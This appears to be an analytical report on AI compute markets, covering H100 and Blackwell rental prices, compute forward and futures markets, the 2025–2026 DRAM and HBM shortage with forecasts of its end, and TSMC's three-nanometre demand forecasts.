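Several firms publish an index of H100 rents, and their indices can disagree. In late May 2026, Silicon Data's index was $2.64 and Ornn's was $2.63. Silicon Data's had risen slowly to that level, while Ornn's had jumped to about $3.20 and then fallen sharply, according to the reference page *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*.

A more serious problem is that posted prices can stay flat while the market tightens. The composite index described in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* combines prices from many providers with a survey of contracts, and gives hyperscalers extra weight. It fell from $2.84 in October 2025 to $2.80 in March 2026, while the one-year contract price rose 38%. On-demand prices stayed between $2.20 and $3.00 until January, and from February SemiAnalysis listed on-demand H100s as sold out.

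Hourly indices also leave out the largest customers. Smalera (2026) pointed out in *Kalshi priced compute. OpenAI's exposure may be different* that OpenAI has committed to more than $300 billion of computing from Oracle over five years and $38 billion from Amazon over seven. At $4 per GPU-hour, roughly the mid-2026 price on a six-year GB300 contract, the Oracle commitment would pay for about 1.7 million GPUs around the clock for five years.

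The table follows the H100 through SemiAnalysis's figures. The range for one-year contracts covers the middle half of the prices it collected.

| Period | One-year contract ($ per hour) | Midpoint | Composite index |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 2.70–3.40 | 3.05 | no figure |
| Second half of 2023 | 2.65–3.30 | 2.98 | 6.62 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 2.20–2.50 | 2.35 | 4.77 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 1.90–2.10 | 2.00 | 3.91 |
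| Second quarter of 2025 | 1.80–2.10 | 1.95 | 3.34 |
| October 2025 | 1.45–1.95 | 1.70 | 2.84 |
| January 2026 | 1.50–2.05 | 1.78 | 2.82 |
| March 2026 | 2.00–2.70 | 2.35 | 2.80 |
| April 2026 | 2.10–2.70 | 2.40 | no figure |

For the rest of 2026 there are only rougher measures. Contracts on the betting exchange Kalshi implied an hourly H100 price of about $2.75 in August, according to the data platform Dune. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), a guide updated in November, listed on-demand prices of $2 to $12, with one aggregator's median near $3.39. Narahari wrote it for Akash, which rented out H100s at $2.73. These prices are not comparable with the one-year contracts in the table, but they do not suggest a collapse.

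### The burst bubble of 2024

David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, made an early case that the industry was overbuilding. In *AI's $600B Question*, published in June 2024, he doubled Nvidia's annual rate of data-centre revenue to cover buildings and energy, then doubled it again so that the companies using the GPUs could earn a 50% margin. He concluded that AI would have to earn $600 billion a year from its customers. Cahn also warned against the belief that everyone needed to stockpile GPUs. His calculation is about whether buyers would recover their money, which they might not do even while GPUs were scarce.

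Eugene Cheah, co-founder of Featherless.AI, which runs open AI models for customers, made a more specific forecast that October. In *$2 H100s*, Cheah (2024) advised readers to rent H100s rather than buy them. In 2023, rents had started at about $4.70 an hour and risen past $8. By August 2024, a bidder could get a few days of H100 time for $1 to $2 an hour.

Cheah's main explanation was resale. In 2023 start-ups had signed contracts of three to five years, often paying at least half in advance, to get to the front of the queue. Many then finished training their models or gave up. They had already spent the money, so any rent they could get for the leftover hours was a gain, and they undercut the regular providers.

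Open-weight models, which anyone can download, had also reduced the need for large clusters. A start-up could adapt Meta's Llama 3 on four servers or fewer, whereas training its own model took 16 or more. Cheah estimated that fewer than 50 teams worldwide were training models from scratch, and that more than 50 H100 clusters were big enough for them. The largest developers were building their own data centres, and H100s delayed from 2023 were arriving.

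Rental prices did fall, but "$8 to $2" exaggerates the drop because it compares what the most desperate buyers paid in 2023 with auction prices for small amounts of leftover capacity in 2024. Prices for one-year contracts fell by about a third between the second half of 2023 and the last quarter of 2024. Large buyers were also still short of GPUs. That same month, Patel and Nishball (2024), in *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy*, reported price cuts for H100s but also that Microsoft was spending about $200 million a month on neocloud GPUs, enough to rent about 110,000 of them at $2.50 an hour each.

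Cheah's investment advice assumed that rents for an H100, which cost about $50,000 to install, would halve over five years. On that assumption, Cheah calculated that an owner whose rent started below $2.85 an hour would do worse than the stock market, and one whose rent started below $1.65 would lose money. One-year contracts averaged about $2.00 an hour at the time. At that rate of decline, they would have fallen to about $1.73 by March 2026, but the actual price was a third higher.

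Even so, an owner who rented out a GPU at $2.00 for the first year and $1.70 for the second would have collected only about $32,000 before electricity costs, even if the GPU was never idle. Cheah was right that rents would fall over the next twelve months, when they dropped another 15%, but wrong to extrapolate the fall over five years.

This interpretation persisted after the market had turned. On 10 December 2025, Crosley (2025) wrote in *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* that supply was catching up with demand and that prices had fallen 64% from their $8 peak. One-year rents had reached their low two months earlier.

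### DeepSeek and Microsoft's leases

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best at reasoning tasks. DeepSeek had estimated that the final training run of R1's base model cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments and the purchase of hardware. Investors concluded that AI might need far fewer chips. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, cutting its market value by nearly $600 billion.

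Microsoft's Satya Nadella responded by citing the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal, because they made coal worth using for more purposes. Nadella expected AI use to grow in the same way as AI became cheaper.

Whether that happens depends on how strongly use responds to price. If computing costs fall to a tenth, each GPU does ten times as much work, so customers need more GPUs only if they use more than ten times as much AI. Economists call this response the elasticity of demand, *e*. When costs fall by a factor of *k*, use grows by *k* to the power *e*, and the number of GPUs needed changes by *k* to the power (*e* − 1). If costs fall tenfold, an elasticity of 1.3 doubles the demand for GPUs and an elasticity of 0.7 halves it. Nobody knew the elasticity for AI in January 2025, so investors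 could reasonably disagree.

H100 rents changed little in the months that followed. The one-year price was about $1.95 in the first and second quarters, then fell to $1.70 by October. Sellers of Nvidia shares had feared a collapse, while Nadella's argument implied a surge.

The evidence since then favours Nadella. SemiAnalysis saw demand for H100s strengthen in late 2025 and listed the adoption of open-weight models, the type DeepSeek makes, among the first causes. Cheah had expected such models to free up GPUs by making training unnecessary, but had also noticed that they increased the computing power needed to run models. The second effect turned out to be larger. However, models also became much better at writing software in the same period, which would have raised demand at any price, so the rise in rents is not a reliable measure of how strongly demand responds to price.

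Another supposed sign of surplus came from Microsoft. In February 2025 analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that the company had cancelled leases for a couple of hundred megawatts of data-centre space. A month later they reported that it had also abandoned projects totalling about 2 gigawatts in the United States and Europe. They suggested that Microsoft had more capacity coming than it needed. Microsoft said that it still planned to spend more than $80 billion on infrastructure that fiscal year.

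TD Cowen also reported that Google and Meta had taken over some of the space, which would have been unlikely in a general surplus. By late 2025 Nadella said that Microsoft had chips but too few buildings with power. The company may have cancelled sites that were in the wrong place or would have opened too late. If it cancelled them because it expected too little demand, that forecast proved wrong within the year.

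### Rents in 2026

Chiam and colleagues wrote that on-demand prices were rising in March 2026 even for chips almost two generations old, and that none of the neoclouds they contacted had a small cluster to rent. SemiAnalysis's report on rentals, published a few weeks later, found that half the providers it asked for 64 H100s or H200s had none left. It also reported that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September, that some were bidding $14 an hour for B200s on Amazon's spot market, and that some tenants were subletting parts of their clusters.

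Demand grew because customers were generating more images and video and running AI agents, programs that carry out long, multi-step tasks. Rising memory prices also limited supply. Server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, so some operators postponed or dropped new clusters, and H100s already in service became more valuable.

SemiAnalysis arranges rentals and sells price data, so it benefits from interest in a tight market. Its one-year rental price comes from a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers, which is better evidence than its anecdotes. In April, SemiAnalysis predicted that rents were more likely to keep rising than to fall. The prediction held until late July. Dune found that Ornn's B200 index then fell 13% in four weeks, while the H200 index ended the period where it had started.

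Quoted rents understate how hard it was to get a GPU. Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026) wrote in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* that in July they knew of only a few neoclouds still offering one-year contracts, and some of those wanted the whole year's rent in advance. For a start-up that borrows at 10% a year, paying up front instead of monthly adds about 5% to the cost. Companies that run models for others fared worst, because they would not commit for longer than a year.

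AI companies passed shortages on to their users. A company that sells fixed-price subscriptions can't charge more when it runs short of computing power, so it limits use. In March 2025 OpenAI restricted image generation in ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said its GPUs were "melting". That August Anthropic set weekly usage limits for Claude subscribers.

In both months H100 rents were flat or falling, so such limits are weak evidence of a general shortage. A company may impose them because it has too few GPUs of the right kind under contract, or to stop a few heavy users from costing more than they pay. By 2026 the rental market was tight as well. Chiam and colleagues estimated that Anthropic added $6 billion of annualised revenue in February, and judged that it would have added more with more computing power.

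### Ageing chips and surplus chips

The rental price of an old GPU can fall even when there is no surplus of computing power. Suppose a new GPU does three times the work of an H100 and rents for $4.50 an hour. No customer who can get the new GPU will pay more than $1.50 an hour for an H100. If the new GPUs are all rented, that limit no longer applies, and the H100 rents for whatever its work is worth to the remaining customers.

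Ageing lowers an old chip's rent relative to a new one's, while a surplus lowers both and leaves GPUs idle. By this test, ageing explains little of the 2024 fall in H100 rents, because the H100's successor, Blackwell, did not ship in large numbers until 2025, and the H200 is the same processor with more memory. New supply and resold contracts explain the fall better, and rents had been abnormally high to start with.

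There appears to have been a brief surplus of new chips in late 2025. The investor Tunguz found that the gap between hourly rents for the B200 and the older H200 shrank to $0.28 in November 2025, as many B200s came onto the market, then widened to $1.80 by April 2026. The H200 lost value relative to the B200, which Tunguz interpreted as depreciation, but H100 rents rose over the same months, so older chips were not losing value in dollars.

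Before late 2025, most observers expected Blackwell's arrival to push H100 rents down sharply, and financial analysts criticised cloud companies for depreciating GPUs over six years. Stephen Balaban of Lambda has since called the claim that GPUs last three to five years "completely false", according to MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve* (2026). Some customers have renewed H100 contracts for another four years, which supports his view. But the newsletter notes that GPU owners did not foresee the coding agents that raised demand in 2026 and don't know whether something similar will follow.

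### Forward prices

Multi-year rental contracts have always contained forward prices, which are agreed today for something delivered later, and the early ones were far too high. Cheah recalled that Nvidia had projected $4 an hour for four years in its marketing, and that providers in 2023 pushed customers to sign for three to five years at $4 or more. By October 2025, a customer who had done so was paying more than twice the going rate for a one-year contract, which was $1.70. A customer who signed for a year at that rate was paying 28% less than a new customer in March 2026. In both cases, the contract price was closer to recent rents than to later ones.

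Prices on longer contracts now imply a steep fall in rents. Nishball and colleagues put a GB300 at $6.75 an hour on a one-year contract and about $4.00 on a six-year one. Six years at $4.00 add up to $24.00, so if the first year accounts for $6.75, the other five average $3.45, about half the current rent. This calculation ignores interest and the discount a provider accepts in return for certainty. Traders call such a market backwardated, meaning that immediate delivery costs more than later delivery. The lower price reflects both ageing and the expectation of more supply, but we cannot tell from these two contracts alone how much is due to each.

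Companies have also begun to publish forward prices. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that Silicon Data had launched a curve that estimates future rates from actual rentals. In July Kalshi followed with curves for the B200, H200 and A100 based on trading in its own contracts (Markets Media's *Kalshi Offers Compute Forward Curves* (2026)). These contracts pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise, so a contract's price is roughly the probability that traders give the event.

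These markets have little track record, and some have few traders. In June, contract prices on Robinhood's *Price of NVIDIA H200 compute by Dec 31, 2026* implied an 85% chance of a price above $5.19 an hour at the end of the year and a 27% chance of one above $5.49, which puts the median forecast at about $5.40. They also implied a 17% chance of a price above $6.09 but only a 16% chance of one above $5.79, which is impossible because any price above $6.09 is also above $5.79. Fortune (2026) reported that on 6 August traders saw a 30% chance that the H200 would average more than $5 an hour that month. Traders had probably become less confident of high rents, but the December contracts have not yet settled.

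Futures on a large exchange might attract more trading. CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) announced H100 and B200 rental futures for 5 October, subject to review by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission. The commission asked for public comments on such contracts in August (Reuters, *US CFTC seeks comment on compute derivatives as AI demand grows*, 2026). CME missed its October date, as Campbell's *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* had reported it would, and the commission extended its review to 9 November, according to EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures* (2026).

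Nvidia already offers neoclouds protection against falling rents through a guarantee programme. It promises to rent a neocloud's GPUs for about six years at prices agreed in advance, in return for a share of what the neocloud earns above those prices. In an example from Nishball and colleagues, the guaranteed price for a GB300 is $3.68 an hour in the first year and averages $2.36 over the six years. If the neocloud rents out the GPU at $6.75 an hour in the first year and Nvidia's share is 40%, Nvidia receives $1.23 an hour and the neocloud keeps $5.52.

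The guaranteed prices are far below current rents, so Nvidia would have to pay only if rents fell sharply. It would then be paying for GPUs that nobody else wanted to rent, probably when few customers were buying new ones.

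## Conventional memory: the shortage that began in 2025 and forecasts of its end

The price rises that led some operators to postpone new clusters in 2026 were mainly in conventional DRAM, since contracts had fixed most HBM prices. The contract price of a standard 16-gigabit chip of DDR5, the current generation, rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 by September 2026. These figures are from Team Group, a Taiwanese memory-module maker, in Herbst (2026), *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*.

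### How AI uses up ordinary memory

HBM already takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM, and Chiam and colleagues expect the ratio to approach four with HBM4 and rise further with its successor, HBM4E. Suppose each wafer of ordinary DRAM holds one unit of memory, and makers move 10 of every 100 wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM.

| | Ordinary DRAM | HBM | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
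| Before the move | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| After, at three to one | 90 | 3.3 | 93.3 |
| After, at four to one | 90 | 2.5 | 92.5 |

Total output falls by about 6.7% at a three-to-one ratio and 7.5% at four to one. Buyers of ordinary memory lose 10% of their supply in both cases, but the higher ratio hurts them because makers need 13.3 wafers instead of 10 to produce the same 3.3 units of HBM.

The actual shift is larger than in this example. Chiam and colleagues' figures for 2026 imply that HBM accounts for about 9% of DRAM demand, measured in bits. Producing that much takes 22% to 28% of the wafers.

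AI servers also need a great deal of ordinary memory. Each CPU in Nvidia's Rubin rack has 1,536 gigabytes of it, three times as much as in the previous generation. The rack's 36 CPUs have about 55,000 gigabytes, while its 72 GPUs have about 21,000 gigabytes of HBM. Demand from servers without accelerators also grew, because cloud companies had begun to replace ageing machines and AI agents do much of their work on ordinary processors. By early 2026 cloud companies were prioritizing general-purpose servers over AI servers, according to TrendForce's *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026).

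Memory makers could not expand quickly. They had cut investment in 2023, and by November 2025 they had almost no stock left, according to TrendForce's *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025). New cleanrooms take years to build, so TrendForce expected makers to increase output in 2026 mainly by adopting newer processes that fit more bits on a wafer. Willy Shih of Harvard Business School expects new factories to reach volume production only in late 2027 or 2028. Buying an existing factory is faster, and Micron arranged to buy one from the Taiwanese chipmaker PSMC. TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026) lists a report forecasting that the factory will add to supply in 2027.

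The shortage has made ordinary DRAM more profitable per wafer than HBM. In the second quarter of 2025, HBM3E cost more than four times as much per bit as DDR5, according to TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025). If a wafer yields three times as many bits of DDR5 as of HBM3E, the HBM3E wafer brought in at least a third more revenue. At $48 a chip, DDR5 now costs $24 per gigabyte, whereas SK Hynix agreed to sell HBM4 in 2026 for about $15 per gigabyte. A wafer of DDR5 therefore brings in roughly five to six times as much revenue as a wafer of HBM4, and DDR5 chips do not have to be stacked.

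HBM even slowed SK Hynix's growth. The company sells proportionally more HBM than Samsung or Micron, and its DRAM revenue grew by 62.5% in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 93.4% for Samsung. TrendForce attributed part of the difference to falling HBM contract prices.

Accelerator designers now have to outbid the buyers of ordinary memory. TrendForce expects HBM4 to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, or $24 to $44 per gigabyte, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). If a gigabyte of HBM4 takes as much wafer capacity as four gigabytes of DDR5, HBM4 would have to cost about $96 per gigabyte to match DDR5's September revenue per wafer.

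### Forecasts made before the shortage

In 2024 most forecasters treated memory as a market recovering from the slump of 2023. Bajarin cites a public model from that year in which revenue from DRAM and flash (the memory used for storage) levels off at $214 billion. The table compares it with two forecasts from 2026. TrendForce's figures for 2026 are derived from the 2027 revenue and growth rates in IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026).

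| Year | 2024 model ($ billion) | Bajarin, July 2026 | TrendForce, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 206 | 230–240 | no figure |
| 2026 | 214 | 550–570 | about 1,010 |
| 2027 | 214 | 800–850 | about 1,570 |

If Bajarin's estimate for 2025 is right, the 2024 model's forecast for that year was only 10–14% too low. Its forecast for 2026 is clearly too low, because DRAM alone brought in $97 billion in the first quarter, 45% of what the model expected from DRAM and flash in the whole year. Bajarin published the July figures in an article about having been too cautious, and his estimate for 2026 is still little more than half of TrendForce's, though the two may not count exactly the same products.

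TrendForce's Avril Wu had already pointed to HBM's effect on conventional DRAM in 2024. But that December, TrendForce forecast that server DRAM prices would fall 5–10% in the next quarter, according to Asia Business Daily's *Even Including HBM... Overall DRAM Prices May Drop Up to 5%*.

When prices started to rise in mid-2025, the cause seemed to be the switch from DDR4 memory to its successor, DDR5. TrendForce forecast that third-quarter prices would rise 40–45% for consumer DDR4 but only 10–15% for conventional DRAM as a whole (I-Connect007's *Transition Between DRAM Generations Drives Diverging 3Q25 Price Trends*). On 10 September, TrendForce still expected DRAM prices to fall in the first half of 2026, although by less than it had earlier (TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025)).

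Nine days later, the *Commercial Times* reported that industry sources expected prices to keep rising through the end of 2026, according to TrendForce's *DDR4, DDR5 October Prices to See Double-Digit Gains* (2025). They were right about the duration, although memory sellers have an interest in such a forecast. In late October TrendForce also forecast that DDR5 prices would rise throughout 2026. Chiam and colleagues had also been writing since the second half of 2025 that memory would move from consumer devices to servers. These forecasts were useful, but they all came after prices had begun to rise.

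### TrendForce's quarterly price forecasts

TrendForce forecasts the average change in DRAM contract prices each quarter, revises the forecast as makers and customers negotiate, and later publishes a result. Its first forecast for the fourth quarter of 2025 is in *DRAM Prices to Continue Rising in 4Q25* (2025), and its first for the first quarter of 2026 is in *Memory Makers Prioritize Server Applications, Driving Across-the-Board Price Increases in 1Q26* (2026). I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* reports the fourth-quarter result.

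| Quarter | Date of forecast | Forecast increase | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth of 2025 | 24 September | 8–13% | 45–50% |
| Fourth of 2025 | 29 October | 18–23% | 45–50% |
| Fourth of 2025 | 26 November | 45–50% | 45–50% |
| First of 2026 | 5 January | 55–60% | 93–98% |
| First of 2026 | 2 February | 90–95% | 93–98% |

The last forecast for each quarter was accurate or nearly so, but it came when the quarter was well under way and customers had signed many of the contracts. A PC maker that budgeted on the first forecast for each quarter would have expected prices to rise by about 74% over the two quarters, but they rose by about 188%.

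In September, TrendForce expected PC sales to decline and PC makers to order less memory. PC shipments were higher than expected, and even the largest PC makers ran down their stocks, according to TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026). TrendForce also underestimated how much cloud companies would pay. When cloud companies accepted higher prices, other customers had to follow or lose their supply.

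The same shortfall can lead to very different prices depending on which customers are willing to buy less. Suppose makers can supply 10% less than customers want, and assume for illustration that a 10% price rise reduces purchases by only about 2%. If all customers react in the same way, the price has to rise by 69% before demand matches supply (0.9^−5 = 1.69). If cloud companies buy half of the memory and refuse to cut back, everyone else has to buy 20% less, and the price has to triple (0.8^−5 = 3.05).

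TrendForce has since revised its forecasts upwards less sharply. In March, TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026) forecast a price increase of 58–63% for the second quarter of 2026, and TrendForce repeated the figure in June. Its *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) forecast an increase of 13–18% for the third quarter.

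Team Group's DDR5 prices allow a rough check of TrendForce's forecasts for the second and third quarters of 2026. The prices rose 5.5-fold between October 2025 and September 2026. The two results in the table account for a factor of 2.9, which leaves a factor of 1.9 for those two quarters. TrendForce's forecasts multiply to 1.85, so they look about right. However, the October price may already have included part of the fourth quarter's increase, in which case the forecasts were too low again.

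It forecast 10–15% for the fourth quarter of 2026 (Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026)) and gave the same figure in mid-November.

### Phones and PCs

Makers of phones and PCs had less to spend on memory than cloud companies did. In the fourth quarter of 2025, suppliers gave priority to server customers and kept PC makers' allocations flat or cut them, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Contract Price Nov. 2025* (2025). In the second quarter of 2026, the price of the memory used in cheaper phones rose by at least 70–75%, TrendForce estimated in *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Continue Rising in 2Q26, Pressuring Smartphone Production* (2026).

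Memory usually makes up 10–15% of the cost of a phone's parts, according to TrendForce. If the price of memory rises fivefold and the phone uses the same amount, the parts cost 40–60% more in total. The manufacturer can charge more, accept a lower margin or install less memory. Apple reportedly raised the starting prices of the iPhone 18 Pro models by $100 and then cut its component orders.

Forecasters who underestimated memory prices also underestimated the effect on sales. In late 2025 TrendForce cut its forecast for 2026 smartphone production from 0.1% growth to a 2% decline, and its forecast for notebooks from 1.7% growth to a 2.4% decline. By November 2026 IDC expected smartphone shipments to fall by 16.7% that year.

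People who build their own PCs are also paying more. In late November a 32-gigabyte DDR5 kit cost about $675 on average in the United States, and the price was still rising, according to Pritchard (2026), in *RAM Prices in 2027*. The 16 chips in such a kit would cost $768 at Team Group's September price of $48 each. Shops may have been selling kits made with cheaper chips, or most makers of consumer kits may pay less than $48 per chip. Even at the retail price, DDR5 costs about $21 per gigabyte, more than HBM4 under the 2026 contracts.

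Weak phone and PC sales do not free enough memory to end the shortage. Chiam and colleagues calculated in March that a 10% cut in consumer device shipments would release about 3% of 2026 DRAM demand, and that a 50% cut would release only 14%. If shipments of all consumer devices fell as much as IDC expects phone shipments to fall, the decline would free just under 5%. Samsung had probably already planned for a 10–15% decline, so much of that memory was going to servers anyway.

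### When the shortage will end

The longest forecast comes from SK Hynix, whose chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, said in July 2026 that 2027 would be the worst year and that the shortage would last at least until 2030 (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*). He spoke on the day the company listed its shares on Nasdaq, while it was negotiating long-term contracts. A customer who believes him has good reason to sign for several years and pay a deposit. His forecast depends on customers still wanting as much memory in 2029 as they ask for now. SK Hynix plans to install machines only as demand requires, which suggests that its managers are not certain of this.

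Gerry Chen, Team Group's chief executive, told investors on 2 November that the worst period, when "even money can't buy goods", would last until the middle of 2027. He does not expect prices to fall in 2027 or supply to match demand before the second half of 2028. Team Group buys memory chips and sells them in modules, so it gains when prices rise while it holds stock. Its gross margin rose from 42.8% in the second quarter to 49.3% in the third. Chen also has an interest in persuading customers to order now. His account of Team Group's own difficulties is more credible, because the company gains nothing by admitting that its suppliers are delivering less than they contracted to and that it has to pay 30–50% more on the spot market.

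Other module makers and their suppliers describe an even worse shortage. In July C. K. Chang, chief executive of the module maker Apacer, warned that DRAM supply could fall by 70% in 2027 (Han, 2026, *Memory module maker Apacer warns 2027 DRAM supply could fall 70%*). In October industry sources expected supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30–50% for two to three quarters (Han, 2026, *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*).

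These figures probably describe the supply left for customers without long-term contracts. They cannot refer to the world's total output, which TrendForce expects to grow strongly from 2026 to 2028. Suppose makers produce 100 units and have promised 60 to cloud companies, which leaves 40 for everyone else. If output grows to 120 and the promises to 100, only 20 are left, half as many as before. *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027* (Han, 2026) reports that Chen expects long-term contracts to worsen the imbalance in 2027 for a similar reason.

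Forecasters who do not sell memory generally expect the shortage to end earlier. Sigmaintell, a consultancy in Beijing, forecast in September that the gap between supply and demand would narrow significantly in 2027 as makers expanded and demand patterns changed. According to Chiang (2026) in *Sigmaintell*, it expects the market to grow through 2028 and perhaps shrink in 2029. The research firm Counterpoint expects prices to stabilise around the middle of 2027.

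Both forecasts depend on new supply arriving on time, and some of it may come from outside the three big makers. The Chinese company CXMT more than doubled its market share to 8% by the first quarter of 2026 and plans to sell shares to pay for more factories, according to ICT Business' *DRAM revenue surges to almost 100 billion in 1Q26*.

Shih warns that memory booms have always ended once the new factories opened. Howell (2026) also points to the risk of overcapacity in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS. Past memory cycles support their concern but are a weaker guide to timing, since the 2022 glut came when demand weakened, not when new factories opened.

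### TrendForce's change of mind in November 2026

In July TrendForce expected prices to keep rising through 2027. On 25 November it lowered its forecast of 2027 DRAM revenue to $1,153 billion, and two days later it published two scenarios. The Japanese site すまほん!! describes them in *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か* (2026). In the base case, price increases shrink each quarter, prices may be flat in the second half of 2027, and prices for every product fall from the first quarter of 2028. In the pessimistic case, prices start to fall in the last quarter of 2027.

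TrendForce revised its forecast partly because some Chinese cloud companies had cut the amount of server memory they planned to buy for 2027 outside their long-term contracts. North American cloud companies quickly bought what the Chinese companies gave up, so total demand is still growing. TrendForce also cited new American restrictions on advanced chips for data centres that serve Chinese companies, a possible change in how Nvidia helps neoclouds with financing, and the effect of the US midterm elections on data-centre construction. Nobody yet knows how much these will reduce demand.

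The pessimistic case resembles the end of the 2021 shortage, with server makers ordering less and companies throughout the supply chain using up their stocks.

Flash memory may already be at that stage. Chinese cloud companies cut their planned 2027 purchases of storage drives because they feared they would not get enough GPUs, and extra American orders did not make up the difference. TrendForce now expects a flash surplus and falling prices in 2027. The two markets differ because makers have moved some flash production lines to DRAM, but the same customers buy both.

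Cloud companies' budgets are another reason to doubt that prices can rise much further. TrendForce estimated in August that DRAM and flash would account for 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while their total spending grew by 50% (*Memory Prices Soar*, 2026). For every $100 they spend in 2026, $53 would go on everything except memory. In 2027 they would spend $150 but have only $48 left for everything else, including processors, buildings and power equipment. That is hard to reconcile with TrendForce's forecast that shipments of Nvidia's NVL72 racks will grow by more than 50% in 2027. Either cloud companies will have to raise their budgets by much more than 50% or memory will have to cost less than TrendForce expected in August.

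In late November Goldman Sachs sharply cut its share price targets for Samsung and SK Hynix, although it thought DRAM supply in 2027 might be the tightest in 15 years. It was more cautious about 2028, according to a headline in 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026). Goldman had also turned cautious on SK Hynix in July 2025, far too early.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as the end. SK Hynix could still be selling everything it makes in 2029 even if prices had fallen for a year, and both Kwak and TrendForce could then claim to be right. Revenue forecasts are a poor guide to whether the market is still tightening. TrendForce expects DRAM revenue to grow by 69% in 2027, but most of that growth comes from price rises in 2026. In mid-November it forecast quarterly price increases of 5–10%, 3–8%, 0–5% and 0–5% for 2027. Even with those small increases, the average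 price in 2027 would be about 45% higher than in 2026, because prices rose so much during 2026.

For the same reason, memory would stay expensive for some time after prices began to fall. If TrendForce's results and forecasts are right, conventional DRAM will cost about seven times as much at the end of 2027 as it did in the third quarter of 2025. Even if prices then fell by 10% in every quarter of 2028, phone and PC makers would end that year paying more than four times the third-quarter 2025 price.

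## Three-nanometre wafers: TSMC's demand forecasts and the shortage of 2026

Accelerators also need processor wafers. TSMC had spare capacity to make these in 2023 but could not make enough by 2026. The shortage was worst in N3, its 3-nanometre family of manufacturing processes. Because a new factory takes years to build, the demand TSMC forecast in 2023 and 2024 largely determined how many N3 wafers it could make in 2026.

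### Forecasts of AI demand

AI processors already made up a larger share of TSMC's revenue in 2024 than the company had forecast in July 2023 for five years later. In 2025 AI accelerators accounted for a high-teens percentage of revenue, according to the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (January 2026).

TSMC later forecast a growth rate for AI accelerators instead of a share of revenue. The October 2025 entry in the table comes from VectorShift's *2025 q3 summary*, an automated summary of that month's call.

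| Date | Forecast for AI accelerators |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | A low-teens percentage of revenue within five years |
| Earlier in 2025 | Growth in the mid-forties per cent a year |
| October 2025 | Growth slightly above the mid-forties |
| January 2026 | Growth approaching the mid-to-high fifties per cent a year from 2024 to 2029 |

The change from the mid-forties to the mid-to-high fifties raised the forecast for 2029 by about half, because over five years, growth of 45% a year multiplies revenue by 6.4 and growth of 57% multiplies it by 9.5. If AI accelerators brought in 15% of TSMC's 2024 revenue of about $90 billion, the implied forecast for 2029 rose from $86 billion to roughly $130 billion.

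TSMC also forecast in January that its total revenue would grow by almost 25% a year over the same period. That would bring 2029 revenue to about $270 billion, with nearly half of it from AI accelerators.

### Forecasts of TSMC's 2026 revenue

TSMC raised its 2026 sales growth forecast on each of its next three quarterly calls. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reported the last increase. The table applies each growth rate to 2025 revenue of $122 billion.

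| Date | Growth forecast for 2026 | Implied revenue ($ billion) | Investment budget ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Close to 30% | 159 | 52–56 |
| April | Above 30% | Over 159 | Upper end of 52–56 |
| July | Slightly above 40% | 171 | 60–64 |
| October | About 44% | 176 | 60–64 |

If TSMC meets its fourth-quarter guidance, the January forecast will have been about 10% too low. Revenue is a poor measure of demand when factories are full, because TSMC cannot sell wafers it has not made. The revisions mostly show that TSMC produced more than it had planned or charged higher prices. In April, TSMC said its first-quarter margin was unexpectedly high partly because it had used more of its capacity than expected.

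N3 accounted for 28% of wafer revenue in the last quarter of 2025 and 33% in the third quarter of 2026. If wafers made up a constant share of TSMC's total revenue, N3 sales rose by about 63% over those three quarters. Sales of 5-nanometre wafers grew by about 11%, although TSMC was converting some of the machines that made them.

By October, TSMC's long-term forecast from January, that sales would grow by an average of 25% a year from 2024 to 2029, also looked too low. After growth of 44% in 2026, sales would need to grow by only 16% a year from 2027 to 2029 to match it.

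### Why TSMC builds cautiously

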